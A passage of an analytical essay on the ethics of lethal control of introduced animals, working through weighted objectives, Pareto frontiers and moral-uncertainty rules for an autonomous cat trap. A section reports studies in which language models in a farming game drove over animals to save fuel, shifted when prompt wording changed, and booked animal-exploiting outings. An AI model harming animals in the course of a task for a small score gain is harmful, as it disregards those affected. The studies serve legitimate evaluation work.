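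The best evidence in the paper is an exchange about rabbits in Australia between Wallach and Peter Fleming, a critic of the movement. Wallach said that killing rabbits had not solved the country's environmental problems, and that dingoes could keep rabbit numbers down if people gave them room. Fleming replied that two introduced viruses had killed millions of rabbits. Together with poisoning and shooting, he said, the viruses had allowed vegetation to recover for 20 years and had saved endangered mammals.

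This is a factual argument. But Wallach called her alternative "both effective and ethical", and evidence that it was ineffective would not oblige her to stop believing it was ethical. Similarly, people who oppose the death penalty often argue that it doesn't deter murder, and many of them would still oppose it if it did. Bobier and Allen say that Wallach "ought to be open" to killing rabbits if it proved best for all the animals involved. Perhaps she should be, but she has ruled out all killing for conservation.

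### Fifty-two criticisms

Simon Coghlan and Adam Cardilini, in *A critical review of the compassionate conservation debate* (2022), think traditional conservationists set a lower moral threshold for intentionally killing a sentient animal than compassionate conservationists do. Under a low threshold, people may kill animals because the alternative would cost money or be very inconvenient, reasons nobody would accept for killing people. Both sides can therefore care about animals and sometimes kill them, yet disagree about when killing is justified.

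Coghlan and Cardilini took 117 critical quotations from 11 papers attacking compassionate conservation and sorted them into 52 distinct criticisms. They are not neutral, since they had defended the movement in print in 2020 and Wallach commented on a draft of the review. But their list is useful even if we disagree with their verdicts, because we can ask what would answer each criticism.

Perhaps ten of the 52 criticisms are mainly factual. Critics say that leaving animals alone is ineffective, that it has worse consequences for the animals, and that the movement's policies would fall hardest on disadvantaged people. They also say that the movement will never gain traction and, elsewhere, that it may appeal to the broad public. Researchers could in principle test all of these claims. About a dozen other criticisms are requests for clarification, such as whether the movement accepts fences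 or captive breeding. The remaining 30 or so are mostly moral or philosophical, such as that the movement ignores tradeoffs or chooses arbitrary criteria for moral concern.

Evidence can't settle some criticisms of compassionate conservation that look factual. In *Deconstructing compassionate conservation*, Hayward's group calls the movement's examples both ineffective and "inherently not compassionate". A field trial could test the first charge but not the second. Coghlan and Cardilini explain why by comparing it to a dispute over unemployment benefits. A conservative who would cut off the long-term unemployed may feel real sympathy for them. A progressive can accept this and still call the policy uncompassionate, because the two disagree about what compassion requires.

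Allen co-authored the two papers that supplied the most quotations, 56 of the 117 between them. One was the paper in which Callen's group warned that the movement would stop much conservation work. That warning is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two approaches are indistinguishable in practice.

### Does killing work?

Killing works best on islands, because new animals can't easily replace the dead ones. Latombe, Arbieu and colleagues, in *Clarifying ethical stances in conservation* (2025), describe eradicating invasive species as among the most effective things conservationists do. They cite a global review by Holly Jones and colleagues, *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains* (2016), which found that 236 native species had benefited from 251 eradications on 181 islands, while seven had suffered. Four threatened species recovered enough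 to move into a lower category of extinction risk. The review covered completed eradications, so it doesn't show how often an attempt fails, as the one on Gough did.

Killing a few feral cats may fail to reduce their numbers, or may even increase them, where other cats can move in. Billie Lazenby and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of low-level culling of feral cats in open populations*, used cameras to count cats in the forests of southern Tasmania before, during and after a small cull. During the cull, the minimum number of cats known to be alive rose by 75 to 211 percent, probably because newcomers arrived once the dominant residents were gone. The trappers could not have detected this increase from their catches, which fell for the same effort as the cull went on.

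The Felixer trial in South Australia took place inside a fence, so it couldn't show whether new cats would replace the dead ones. Anyone who designs an autonomous trap for open country should worry that a system that measures success by its own kills, or by how rarely it detects a cat, might record progress while the population doubles.

Killing one predator can also help another. In *Introduced species are animals too* (2022), Coghlan and Cardilini warn that killing dingoes can increase the number of foxes and reduce the number of small mammals. Colman and colleagues (2014) compared areas with and without dingo poisoning at each of seven forest sites in southern Australia. Foxes were more active and small mammals were scarcer in the poisoned areas, though other differences between the areas may explain part of the result. Allen and another group of colleagues (2013) ran poisoning experiments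 at nine sites in the Australian rangelands and found that foxes and cats were generally no more abundant where they had poisoned dingoes. Bobier and Allen's description of the debate is accurate here, and more fieldwork could settle whether killing dingoes increases the number of foxes.

The evidence for non-lethal methods is also mixed. Wallach's group praises a project that used guardian dogs to protect a colony of little penguins from foxes. The colony recovered without anyone killing a fox, but Bobier and Allen object that the method still harms foxes, dogs and penguins. Lethal control on the mainland is not well documented either. In *Summoning compassion to address the challenges of conservation*, Wallach and her colleagues cite a review of Australian pest control in which fewer than 3 percent of programmes followed basic experimental design.

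Wallach's group also cites robotic "grooming traps" for cats as technology that lets conservationists harm animals "with alarming efficiency". Traditional conservationists would consider a more efficient Felixer an improvement, but Wallach's group objects partly to the efficiency itself.

### Two camps or one?

The largest survey of conservationists, *The global conservation movement is diverse but not divided* (Sandbrook, Fisher and colleagues, 2019), asked 9,264 people in 149 countries how far they agreed with 38 statements about conservation. Their answers varied along three dimensions: support for putting people at the centre of conservation (opposed by 5.4 percent), for protecting nature on scientific grounds (opposed by 2.3 percent), and for working with markets and corporations (opposed by 28.1 percent). Opinions formed a single spread, with no distinct clusters of like-minded respondents.

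This is weaker evidence about killing than it may seem, because Sandbrook and colleagues designed the questions around a debate about markets and human needs and did not make respondents choose between conflicting goals. They also recruited through mailing lists and social media, which over-represented highly educated people from wealthy and English-speaking countries. One result is relevant to lethal control. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Conservation aims set out ahead of UN summit*, 35 percent thought that non-native species offer little value to conservation, and half disagreed. People who disagree about that may also disagree about whether an eradication has succeeded, even when they agree on the animal counts.

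Other surveys suggest that many professionals hold part of each position. *A global analysis of factors predicting conservationists' values* (Luque-Lora, 2022) cites several surveys in which a significant proportion of conservationists cared about animals' welfare and thought animals' lives had worth in themselves. *Conservation professionals agree on challenges to coexisting with large carnivores* (Lute, Carter and colleagues) found that the professionals agreed on the challenges but not on the solutions.

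Faunalytics' *Compassionate Conservation*, a summary from a research group that serves animal advocates, describes a study published in 2025 in which 27 compassionate conservationists rated 100 possible actions. They strongly supported 35 and were divided over 45, including contraception and returning animals to the wild. All 27 rejected killing traps, targeted poisoning and broad-scale poisoning. The actions were hypothetical, and the participants might choose differently in the field. They asked for evidence of effectiveness, which might well move them on contraception. But they were united against poisoning, so they would presumably reject a Felixer, which is a targeted poisoning device, however accurate it became.

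The public may be more reluctant to kill than the agencies that manage wildlife. Dubois and Harshaw (2013), in *Exploring Humane Dimensions*, found in an online survey of 351 people in British Columbia that many would not sacrifice individual animals to protect a population, or kill other species to protect an endangered one. Lute and Attari, in *Public preferences for species conservation*, likewise concluded that wildlife management may be out of line with public preferences in some areas. But the British Columbia survey was small and exploratory, and submissions to New Zealand's consultation on feral cats suggested the opposite, so this evidence does not justify building "the public's view" into a machine.

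### When the facts are agreed

Latombe and colleagues adapt the trolley problem to show what the two sides could still dispute if they agreed on every fact. In the original thought experiment, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the conservation version, animals are on the tracks and the trolley is an environmental change. For example, a lake is drying out and its beavers will die, and diverting a river would save them but kill the beavers that live along it. Latombe and colleagues vary the problem one feature at a time, and they don't try to say which answers are right.

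People who value individual animals look at how many would die, while people who value species look at what share of the species would be lost. Killing a large population of house mice to save a few rare albatrosses looks bad by the first measure and good by the second. A perfect census of both species would not settle which measure matters.

Two people could also accept the same forecast and choose opposite plans because they weigh future deaths differently. Suppose eradicating the cats in an area means killing 1,000 this year and none afterwards, while controlling them means killing 100 every year indefinitely. After ten years the totals are equal, and from then on control has killed more cats. But if each year's deaths count for 10 percent less than those of the year before, the weighted total for control is 100 + 90 + 81 and so on, which always stays below 1,000. The two people might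 also disagree about whether to count ducks that will hatch only if the cats are removed.

People can agree on the probabilities and still disagree about what to do. For example, removing a cat might have a 0.7 chance of saving ten ducks and a 0.3 chance of causing five more duck deaths, because the stoats it used to eat would multiply. On average, removal would save 5.5 ducks (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5). Someone who goes by the average would remove the cat, while someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome would leave it alone. Better data could change the probabilities but wouldn't settle how cautious to be.

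The dispute about causal role is probably the deepest. In studies of the original trolley problem, about 90 percent of people would divert the trolley, but most would refuse to push a very large person off a footbridge to stop it, although one person dies and five live either way. Latombe and colleagues present two versions for invasive species, and in both the invasive animal sets the trolley moving. In one, a lever diverts the trolley onto a path where it kills the animal, much as managers might change a habitat in a way that harms invaders. In the other, a button kills the animal directly, which stops the trolley and is closer to shooting the animal.

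As with killing and letting die, a strict consequentialist sees no difference between the lever and the button, while someone committed to "first, do no harm" may see a large one. Supporters of compassionate conservation can disagree about these distinctions, and Tristan Katz's *Taking natural harms seriously in compassionate conservation* argues for revising the movement's framework. Autonomous machines complicate the matter further because an engineer may choose a setting that causes a cat's death months later, without ever seeing the cat. Brain imaging suggests that people react less emotionally to the idea of killing with a lever than with their hands. A remote death may therefore feel more acceptable than a shooting, but that feeling is no reason to think it is more acceptable.

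Compassionate conservationists could fairly object that the trolley problem allows only two options, since they usually advise looking for a third. Latombe and colleagues acknowledge that real managers often combine several actions. Whether a good alternative exists in a given place is a factual question, and often the one most worth investigating.

### Asking what would change the recommendation

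Before anyone collects data, a designer can ask each side of a dispute whether any obtainable finding would change its recommendation. If no finding would, the disagreement is moral.

A traditional conservationist who supports putting Felixers in an open forest should be able to name a finding that would change her mind, such as a rise in cat numbers like the one in Tasmania. Wallach would presumably oppose the devices whether cat numbers rose or fell. Evidence could therefore end the practical dispute only by showing that the killing fails, because both of them would then want the Felixers removed.

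Coghlan and Cardilini write that some less absolute members of the movement may accept killing as a rare last resort if it is nearly certain to save an endangered species. Suppose one of them would agree to a cull if it had at least a 95 percent chance of saving the pāteke, and a traditional conservationist would agree if it had at least a 40 percent chance. If a study put the chance at 98 percent, both would support the cull, and if it put the chance at 10 percent, neither would. At 60 percent they would still disagree, because they differ on how much certainty a killing requires.

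Sometimes people name a finding that nobody can get. Often the best way to learn how a predator affects its prey is to remove it from some places and not others, but all 27 compassionate conservationists in the 2025 study rejected removal experiments. Nobody can rerun the last three years at Purerua without the cat, either. These disagreements are factual in principle, but the designer has to choose the settings without knowing the answer.

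In the case of Nine Lives, a vet might have been able to settle the question for someone who would have spared the caged cat only if it could live tolerably in an enclosure. The vet's answer would not have settled it for someone who thought the cat's life wasn't worth the cost of the enclosure, or for someone who thought that nobody may kill a healthy animal.

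## What happens when competing values become weights in one objective?

A conservation agency that has to act this season can't wait for everyone to agree on how much a cat's life should count. Many agencies use *structured decision making*, a method that states the tradeoffs openly. *Using Decision Science for Monitoring Threatened Western Snowy Plovers to Inform Recovery* describes its five steps as framing the problem, stating objectives, listing possible actions, predicting how each action would affect each objective, and comparing the tradeoffs. To compare ways of monitoring this threatened shorebird, the project's researchers used multi-attribute utility theory, which scores every option on every objective and combines the scores using weights.

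Lynch, Allen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explicit value trade-offs in conservation* that conservationists should include animal welfare among their objectives. They say wildlife managers trade values off against each other whether they admit it or not, and so should do it openly. They warn policymakers against promises of a "win–win" and advice to "listen to the science", since both can hide a choice between values. If an agency publishes its weights, critics of a decision can challenge the weights without disputing the duck counts. Lynch and colleagues don't expect the method to produce consensus or a single right answer, because the result depends on the weights and on who takes part.

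Benjamin Allen and Jordan Hampton, who co-wrote the article, have criticised compassionate conservation, and the group takes a broadly consequentialist view. The group is "confident" that openness can reduce conflict, but the article doesn't test this for animal welfare, and openness might increase conflict instead. If an agency announced how many cats it would kill to save one duck, its opponents could use that figure to campaign against it. A better argument for openness is that people can challenge the weights only if they can see them.

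### Which harms, which animals and for how long?

Before giving animal welfare a weight, people have to decide what to count, and Lynch and colleagues distinguish three choices. *Limits* are which harms count, for example whether to count only the pain that people cause or also the pain of an elk that a wolf catches. *Scope* is which species count. *Scale* is the length of time to consider, which could be one generation of animals or many.

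They illustrate this with Yellowstone National Park in the United States. In 1995 wildlife managers reintroduced grey wolves to restore the park's wildness and biodiversity. The wolves multiplied faster than anyone expected. Grazing animals declined, riverside habitats recovered and bird diversity rose, although ecologists dispute how much of this the wolves caused. The wolves also killed large numbers of animals, often painfully, and exposed the survivors to more stress and a higher risk of injury. Relocation harmed some of the wolves, and people killed others.

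Lynch and colleagues think the reintroduction might not have gone ahead if managers had put animal welfare first. But some conservationists don't count suffering caused by natural predation, even when people introduced the predator, so they would give the suffering of the wolves' prey no weight. The scope of the count also matters, because counting only wolves would give a different result from counting elk and cattle as well. So does the time scale. The first elk to meet the wolves were clearly worse off, but a longer count might include later elk that avoided starvation because the herds were smaller. Two people could therefore give animal welfare the same high weight and still disagree about whether to reintroduce wolves.

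### An invented reserve

The numbers in this example are invented. A reserve contains a threatened mammal and introduced cats, which eat the mammal and many other animals. The managers have an autonomous system with three settings. On "kill", it poisons cats. On "capture", it cages them for people to take away, though a few animals die in the traps. On "record only", it takes photographs. The table shows what the managers expect over the next ten years.

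| Setting | Chance of losing the mammal | Animals the system kills | Prey the remaining cats kill | Score, ignoring prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | 10% | 42 | 500 | −10 − 42w |
| Capture | 30% | 5 | 1,500 | −30 − 5w |
| Record only | 60% | 0 | 6,000 | −60 |

The score comes from a simple objective:

score = −100 × (chance of loss) − w × (animals killed)

Certain loss of the mammal subtracts 100 points from an option's score, each animal the system kills subtracts w points, and the best option is the one with the highest score. "Kill" scores higher than "capture" when −10 − 42w is greater than −30 − 5w, which simplifies to 37w < 20, or w below about 0.54. "Capture" scores higher than "record only" when w is below 6. The system should therefore kill if w is below 0.54, capture if w is between 0.54 and 6, and only record if w is above 6.

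These weights are easier to judge as exchange rates. At a w of 0.54, losing the mammal is as bad as killing 185 animals, and at a w of 6 it is as bad as killing about 17. A manager who found both figures hard to judge could instead ask herself whether she would kill 37 more animals to cut the chance of loss from 30 percent to 10 percent.

Now suppose the designer also counts prey deaths, at the same weight. The scores become −10 − 542w for "kill", −30 − 1,505w for "capture" and −60 − 6,000w for "record only". "Kill" wins at every positive weight, and raising w only increases its lead. If a designer had set w at 7 to stop the machine from killing and a colleague then added prey deaths, the machine would kill. Hampton, Warburton and Sandøe made this argument for counting every harm. In this reserve, the decision about what to count matters more than the weight.

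The prey column probably exaggerates the harm. A mouse that no cat eats still dies, perhaps from hunger or killed by an owl. If the mouse population is stable, as many mice die as are born, however many cats there are. A more careful count would estimate how much earlier or more painfully the cats' prey die than they would have otherwise.

Better equipment can also change the answer. If the objective again counts only the animals that the system kills, and improved traps cut the chance of loss under "capture" from 30 percent to 12, "kill" wins only when w is below 0.054. Losing the mammal would then have to be worse than killing 1,850 animals. "Capture" wins from there up to a w of 9.6. With the old traps, a manager with a w of 0.1 would have chosen to kill, and one with a w of 7 would only have recorded. With the new traps, both would choose "capture", even though each still gives a cat's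 life the same weight.

### Does a mouse count for as much as a cat?

The calculation with prey gave every animal the same weight. Suppose instead that each prey death counts for a fraction v of a cat's. "Kill" then causes 42 + 500v weighted deaths and "capture" causes 5 + 1,500v. "Kill" has the lower total only if v is above 0.037, in which case it wins at every positive w. If the prey are mostly insects and the designer sets v at 0.01, the totals are 47 for "kill", 20 for "capture" and 60 for "record only". "Kill" then wins only when w is below 0.74, and "capture" wins above that.

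There is no agreed way to find v. Lynch and colleagues write that scientists and philosophers are only beginning to work out how to compare welfare across species, and cite *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), a book edited by the philosopher Bob Fischer. A vet can often tell whether a cat is doing better than it was last week, but it is much harder to tell whether a cat at its worst feels worse than a mouse at its worst. Fischer and his collaborators approach this through the "welfare range", the difference between the best and the worst that an animal can feel. Nobody can measure it directly, so researchers infer it from behaviour and nervous systems, and their estimates depend on which traits they think matter.

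Even a reliable welfare range would not determine v, because v also depends on how bad death is for the animal. Someone might think death is worse for an animal that would have lived another ten years than for one that would have lived another month. Regan would object to the whole exercise, since he held that all subjects of a life have equal inherent value.

Affection influences people's intuitions about the value of animals. When researchers asked adults and children whether to save a dog or a pig, both groups clearly favoured the dog. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) reports that language models were roughly neutral when given the same choice. The models were not more impartial in general, however, since they favoured a human over a dog more strongly than adults did. Pigs and dogs may well have similar capacities for suffering, so if a designer took v from public opinion, it would partly reflect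 people's attachment to dogs as pets.

### Narrowing the options without choosing a weight

A designer who doesn't want to choose w can still discard any option that isn't on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options that no other option beats on one value without doing worse on another. If the values are the mammal's survival and the number of animals the system kills, all three settings in the reserve are on the frontier, because each setting that is safer for the mammal also kills more animals. Suppose the managers also had an old poison that left a 15 percent chance of losing the mammal and killed 60 animals. "Kill" is better on both values, so they could discard the old poison without choosing w.

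That still leaves three settings, and the machine can run only one at a time. Drawing the frontier also takes moral judgement. If the designer adds prey deaths to the system's own kills, "kill" is best for the mammal and causes the fewest total deaths, so it is the only setting on the frontier. If the designer counts them separately, because killing seems worse than letting die, all three settings are on the frontier.

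Some options on the frontier are not the best choice at any weight. Suppose "capture" left a 40 percent chance of loss and killed 30 animals. It would still be on the frontier, but it would beat "kill" only when w was above 2.5 and beat "record only" only when w was below 0.67, and no weight satisfies both conditions. Yet a manager who wanted to kill at most 35 animals and keep the chance of loss below 50 percent would choose "capture", the only setting that meets both limits. Weights are therefore not the only reasonable way to combine two values, and a designer who uses them rules out some compromises before looking at any data.

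### What if there is no right weight?

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some values are *incommensurable*, meaning that there is no common measure by which to rank them. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies this to AI. In his view, there is no right number for a weight such as w. He thinks a Pareto frontier only postpones the problem, because the machine eventually has to act, and then somebody has to weight the values, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person each time.

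Spizzirri argues that people also disagree about higher-level rules for settling conflicts between values, so a designer who looks for such a rule needs another rule to choose among them, and so on without end.

The usual reply is that every action implies some tradeoff. *Six Common Mistakes in Conservation Priority Setting* puts it in terms of money: "every good thing we do is another good thing we do not". In the reserve, leaving the system switched off is also a choice, with a 60 percent chance of losing the mammal. Leaving animal deaths out of the formula is a choice too, since it sets w to zero.

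This reply is right that action forces a tradeoff, but a manager's choices may not fit a single weight. A manager who chooses "kill" in the reserve has acted as if w were somewhere below 0.54. Next year, in another reserve, she might make a choice that only a higher w would justify, and then no single weight would describe both choices. Having to choose also doesn't show that one choice is correct, so Spizzirri can accept that action forces a tradeoff and still deny that any formula gets the tradeoff right.

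But incommensurability doesn't make all weights equally defensible. Hardly anyone would kill 42 animals to reduce the chance of extinction by one in a billion, and hardly anyone outside the strictest animal-rights position would let a species disappear to avoid one accidental death in a trap. Reasonable people might hold a range of weights between these extremes, and the designer can check whether the choice of setting changes within that range. With the better traps, the choice stays the same for any w between 0.054 and 9.6, so people who equate the loss of the mammal with anywhere from 11 to 1,800 deaths can all accept "capture". With the original traps, the choice does change within the range, and Spizzirri's objection applies in full.

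His remedy is to keep the specification open to revision. He accepts that a fixed one is often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor, which describes a Felixer fairly well. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, also object to fixing ethical preferences at the design stage. They propose that engineers fix the legal and safety limits, and that the system revise its other priorities while it runs by negotiating among the people it affects. Their example is a monitoring drone whose acceptable disturbance to wildlife might depend on the season. This approach suits a drone, which can fly higher after a revision, better than a machine that kills, because revising w can't reverse a death. Animals also can't take part in the negotiation, so somebody would have to decide who speaks for them.

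### Learning the weights from people

A designer could try to infer w from people's choices instead of choosing it directly. Palmer and colleagues (2026) did something similar in New Zealand, using choice modelling. They asked 4,058 people to make ten choices each between two methods of controlling introduced predators. The methods differed in cost, in the pain they caused, and in the danger they posed to other animals and the environment. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much each feature mattered.

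On average, people cared more about moderate contamination or moderate harm to other animals than about moderate pain for the predators. But when the killing would be ongoing, they cared more about severe pain than about moderate environmental harm. They cared less about pain when the killing would end once the predators were eradicated. A single fixed weight on pain would therefore misrepresent their views, because how much pain mattered to them depended on its severity and on whether the killing would end.

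According to Faunalytics' *What Trade-Offs Will The Public Accept In Predator Control Debates?*, between 4 and 25 percent of people surveyed, depending on the question, said neither method was acceptable under any circumstances. No weight can express that refusal, so an average weight leaves it out. Because the pairs compared ways to kill predators, the study is better evidence for choosing a poison than for deciding whether to use one.

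Spizzirri's deeper objection to learned weights is that what people choose doesn't show what they ought to choose. A person might prefer the cheaper poison out of conviction, haste or a misunderstanding, and the data would look the same. The objection seems right, but it applies equally to a designer who picks w alone. A designer who uses the survey at least knows what 4,058 other people would pick.

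### Do language models have weights to learn from?

Language models are trained on a great deal of what people have written about animals, so a designer might use one to supply the weights or make the decisions. That would work only if the model's choices were consistent enough for some set of weights to describe them. At a minimum, the choices must be *transitive*, meaning that if the model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it also judges A worse than C. Numerical scores are always transitive, so no score can describe judgements that form a cycle.

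*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models meet this condition. The researchers gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each description broke one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical wellbeing. Comparing every principle with every other takes 21 pairs. The researchers repeated these pairs at six levels of severity and in two orders, which produced 60 sets of choices across the five models.

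In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking in the weak sense that it never favored the lower-ranked wrong in any pair. Only 8 sets fitted decisively, with at least 90 percent probability on the higher-ranked wrong in every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. If a model had tossed a coin for each pair, only about one set in 416 would have fitted any ranking, even weakly.

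However, swapping which description came first changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. Averaging each model's answers hid this instability and made four of the five models appear to share almost the same hierarchy, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the model's separate sets. A designer who learned weights from these averages would copy a ranking the model had never followed.

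The researchers tested the models with reasoning switched off and took each answer from the first word fragment the model would produce, so newer models that reason before answering may do better. The wrongs in the test also involved people rather than predators. Human moral judgements shift with the order of presentation too, but it is unsettled whether they shift as much as the models' do.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier claim by Mazeika and colleagues that large models have coherent values with stable exchange rates. The study let five models reason and had them compare outcomes that included saving 100 cats, dogs, bees or elephants. Each model made the comparisons while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no writing task. The broad order of outcomes stayed largely the same, but for a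 typical pair of outcomes, the exchange rate in one context was 2.47 times the rate in another. Rankings among the animals changed more often than rankings in any other category, although the value of animals relative to money moved somewhat less than average. In the invented reserve, multiplying w by 2.47 would raise it from 0.3 to 0.74 and change the setting from "kill" to "capture".

### What a model will pay to spare an animal

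The best recent measurements come from *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), a farming game in which nine models drove tractors to collect corn. When an animal blocked the way, the tractor stopped, and the model could drive over the animal with no fuel penalty or go around it, usually for a penalty of two units. Hitting a rock carried a ten-unit penalty, and the models avoided almost all the rocks, so they could evidently account for fuel penalties.

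The models were told that their score would depend partly on their morality, which the instructions did not define. GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4 percent of the animals it met, and GPT-4o mini drove over 98.8 percent. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. If so, that is a bad sign for conservation, where most animals have no owner.

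A model with a fixed weight on animals would drive around them when the detour penalty was below a certain threshold and over them when it was above. Claude Sonnet 5 killed 17 percent of the animals when the penalty was one unit and 39 percent when it was eight, so its killing rate rose with the penalty instead of jumping from zero to 100 percent at a threshold. Some models drove over animals even when the detour carried no penalty, as about a fifth of detours did, which no positive weight on animals could explain.

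Small changes to the instructions affected the models' choices far more than the price did. Without the morality criterion, six models that reason before answering killed at least 84 percent of the animals, and Terra's rate rose from 0.4 percent to 100. Keeping the criterion but adding four points about how the tractor works raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from about 4 percent to 39, while filler text of the same length had no such effect. This matters for a real trap, which would come with pages of operating instructions.

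No animals died in the game, and some models remarked that it was a game, so they might behave differently with real animals. Another test gives a further reason not to describe a model's weight on animals as one number. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to book outings for customers who hadn't mentioned animal welfare. None avoided animal exploitation more often than random booking would have. This is partly because the researchers designed the test so that a harmful outing was the closest match to each request, so a low score may reflect obedience to the customer more than indifference to animals. When the instructions described a travel company that cares about animals, the rate of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. Of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best as a travel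 agent and worst in the tractor game.

Stating the value explicitly works better than leaving a model to infer it. When Brazilek and colleagues told Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 that their treatment of animals would count towards the score, both killed fewer than 1 percent. Training may also work. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained an open-source model to have a chosen level of aversion to financial risk, then recovered that level from its decisions about investments it had never seen. Nobody has shown that this works for animal deaths. If it did, an engineer could train the reserve's system to have a w of 0.5, and it would poison the cats if it had only the original traps but cage them if it had the better ones.

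## How can a system act when it is unsure which ethical theory is right?

The weight w in the invented reserve suits a designer who thinks the mammal's survival and the lives of other animals both count. Another designer might think only one of them counts but be unsure which. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 in a species theory, which scores each setting only by the chance of losing the mammal, and 0.4 in an animal theory, which scores it only by the number of animals the system kills. Hardly any conservationist holds a view this crude, but simple theories keep the arithmetic short. The table gives the *choiceworthiness* of each setting under each theory, meaning how strongly the theory favours it.

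| Setting | Species theory (credence 0.6) | Animal theory (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Kill | −10 | −42 |
| Capture | −30 | −5 |
| Record only | −60 | 0 |

Some philosophers think an engineer's moral doubt should make no difference to what she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her evidence about the facts, whatever she believes about morality. Weatherson objects that someone who acts on her moral credences cares about doing right as such, when she should care about the things that make an act right. That may be a fair criticism of a person's motives, but an engineer who doesn't know which theory is true can't program a trap to follow it, so she needs some other instruction.

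### Following the likeliest theory

*My Favourite Theory* is the rule that an agent should act on the theory it has the highest credence in and ignore the others. Here that is the species theory, so the system kills the animals.

The result depends on how the designer counts theories. Suppose she divides her species theory into two versions, one concerned with the next ten years and the other with the next fifty, and gives each a credence of 0.3. Both versions still support killing, but the animal theory, at 0.4, now has the highest credence, so the system only records.

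Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the rule in 2014 and proposed treating two views as one theory only if they could never recommend different acts. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that a real person would then have very little credence in even her favourite theory. In their example, someone gives 2 percent credence to utilitarianism and 1 percent to each of 98 slightly different theories that favour the worse-off. Under the rule, she would follow utilitarianism even where it conflicts with all 98 others. Gustafsson abandoned the rule in 2022 because it can recommend a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory the person takes seriously, than another series open to her.

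*My Favourite Option* avoids the counting problem by choosing the option most likely to be right. In the reserve it chooses "kill", which has a 0.6 probability of being right however many versions of the species theory there are. But it can't choose "capture", because neither theory ranks "capture" first. MacAskill and his co-authors think this is a serious fault. They describe Susan, who thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. Two of her options are each fine on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and the third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems the sensible choice, but *My Favourite Option* can't choose it because Susan is certain that it is wrong.

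### Averaging over the theories

The best-known way to allow such compromises is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. The designer multiplies each theory's score by her credence in the theory and adds the results:

expected choiceworthiness = 0.6 × (species score) + 0.4 × (animal score)

This gives −22.8 for "kill", −20 for "capture" and −36 for "record only", so the system captures.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral doubt deserves the same treatment as any other doubt. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of pi should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7, even though it could not have been different. They also imagine Sophie, who would never eat a person and is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about which experiences make a creature a person.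 It would be strange if she had to settle that before she knew how to decide whether to eat chicken.

The average is equivalent to the earlier weighted objective with w set at 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, which falls in the range where "capture" wins. A machine built by a doubtful designer would therefore behave the same way as one built by a designer who was certain that both values count. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, thinks the second designer understands morality better, because several conflicting moral considerations can be valid at once, and researchers who describe this as uncertainty over one correct theory have misread it. The designs would differ over time, because a good argument for the animal theory could move the doubtful designer's credence in it towards 1, while the second designer is not trying to decide which theory is correct.

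Yaacov also objects to systems that add up scores from several perspectives, because careful deliberation may show that the scores misdescribe the situation. A Felixer has no time to deliberate as a cat walks past. Yaacov proposes that a slower system do the reasoning and train a faster one, but a trap would still encounter cases that the slower system's reasoning had not covered.

### Do the theories share a scale?

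The average treats one point of extinction risk on the species theory as equal to one dead animal on the animal theory, but neither theory supports that. If the designer multiplies the animal theory's scores by 10, the totals become −174 for killing, −38 for capturing and −36 for recording, so the system only records. If she divides them by 10, the totals are about −7.7, −18.2 and −36, so it kills. Neither change affects the animal theory's own recommendations, since its ranking and the proportions between its scores stay the same. Capturing has the highest total only if the multiplier is between about 0.8 and 9.

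Philosophers call this the problem of *intertheoretic comparison*. One approach is to find something that has value under both theories and use it as a common unit. If the designer were choosing between the animal theory and a theory under which both animals and species have value, she could give an animal's death the same score in each. But her two actual theories have no value in common, so she cannot use this method.

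Even theories that assign numerical values can be hard to compare. MacAskill and his co-authors compare utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse-off. Suppose a drug gives a patient nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If the patient has lived 16 years, the drug is worth 9 units to the utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian (√25 − √16). If the patient has lived 64 years, it is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but about 0.54 to the prioritarian. The ratio between the two values rises from 9 to 1 to about 16.5 to 1, so "saving a life" can't serve as the common unit.

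Others suggest that all theories measure choiceworthiness on one universal scale. If so, two versions of the animal theory could be identical except that one scores everything ten times higher. Both would recommend the same acts in every situation, so it is hard to see what evidence could favour one over the other. Yet the designer's choice between them determines whether the system captures cats.

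### Giving each theory an equal say

A designer who can't compare the theories can still try to stop either from gaining influence through the size of its numbers. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that each theory's best available option should count as equal to every other theory's best, and its worst as equal to their worst. MacAskill and his co-authors prefer *variance normalisation*, which gives each theory's scores the same spread:

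normalised score = (score − the theory's mean score) / (standard deviation of its scores)

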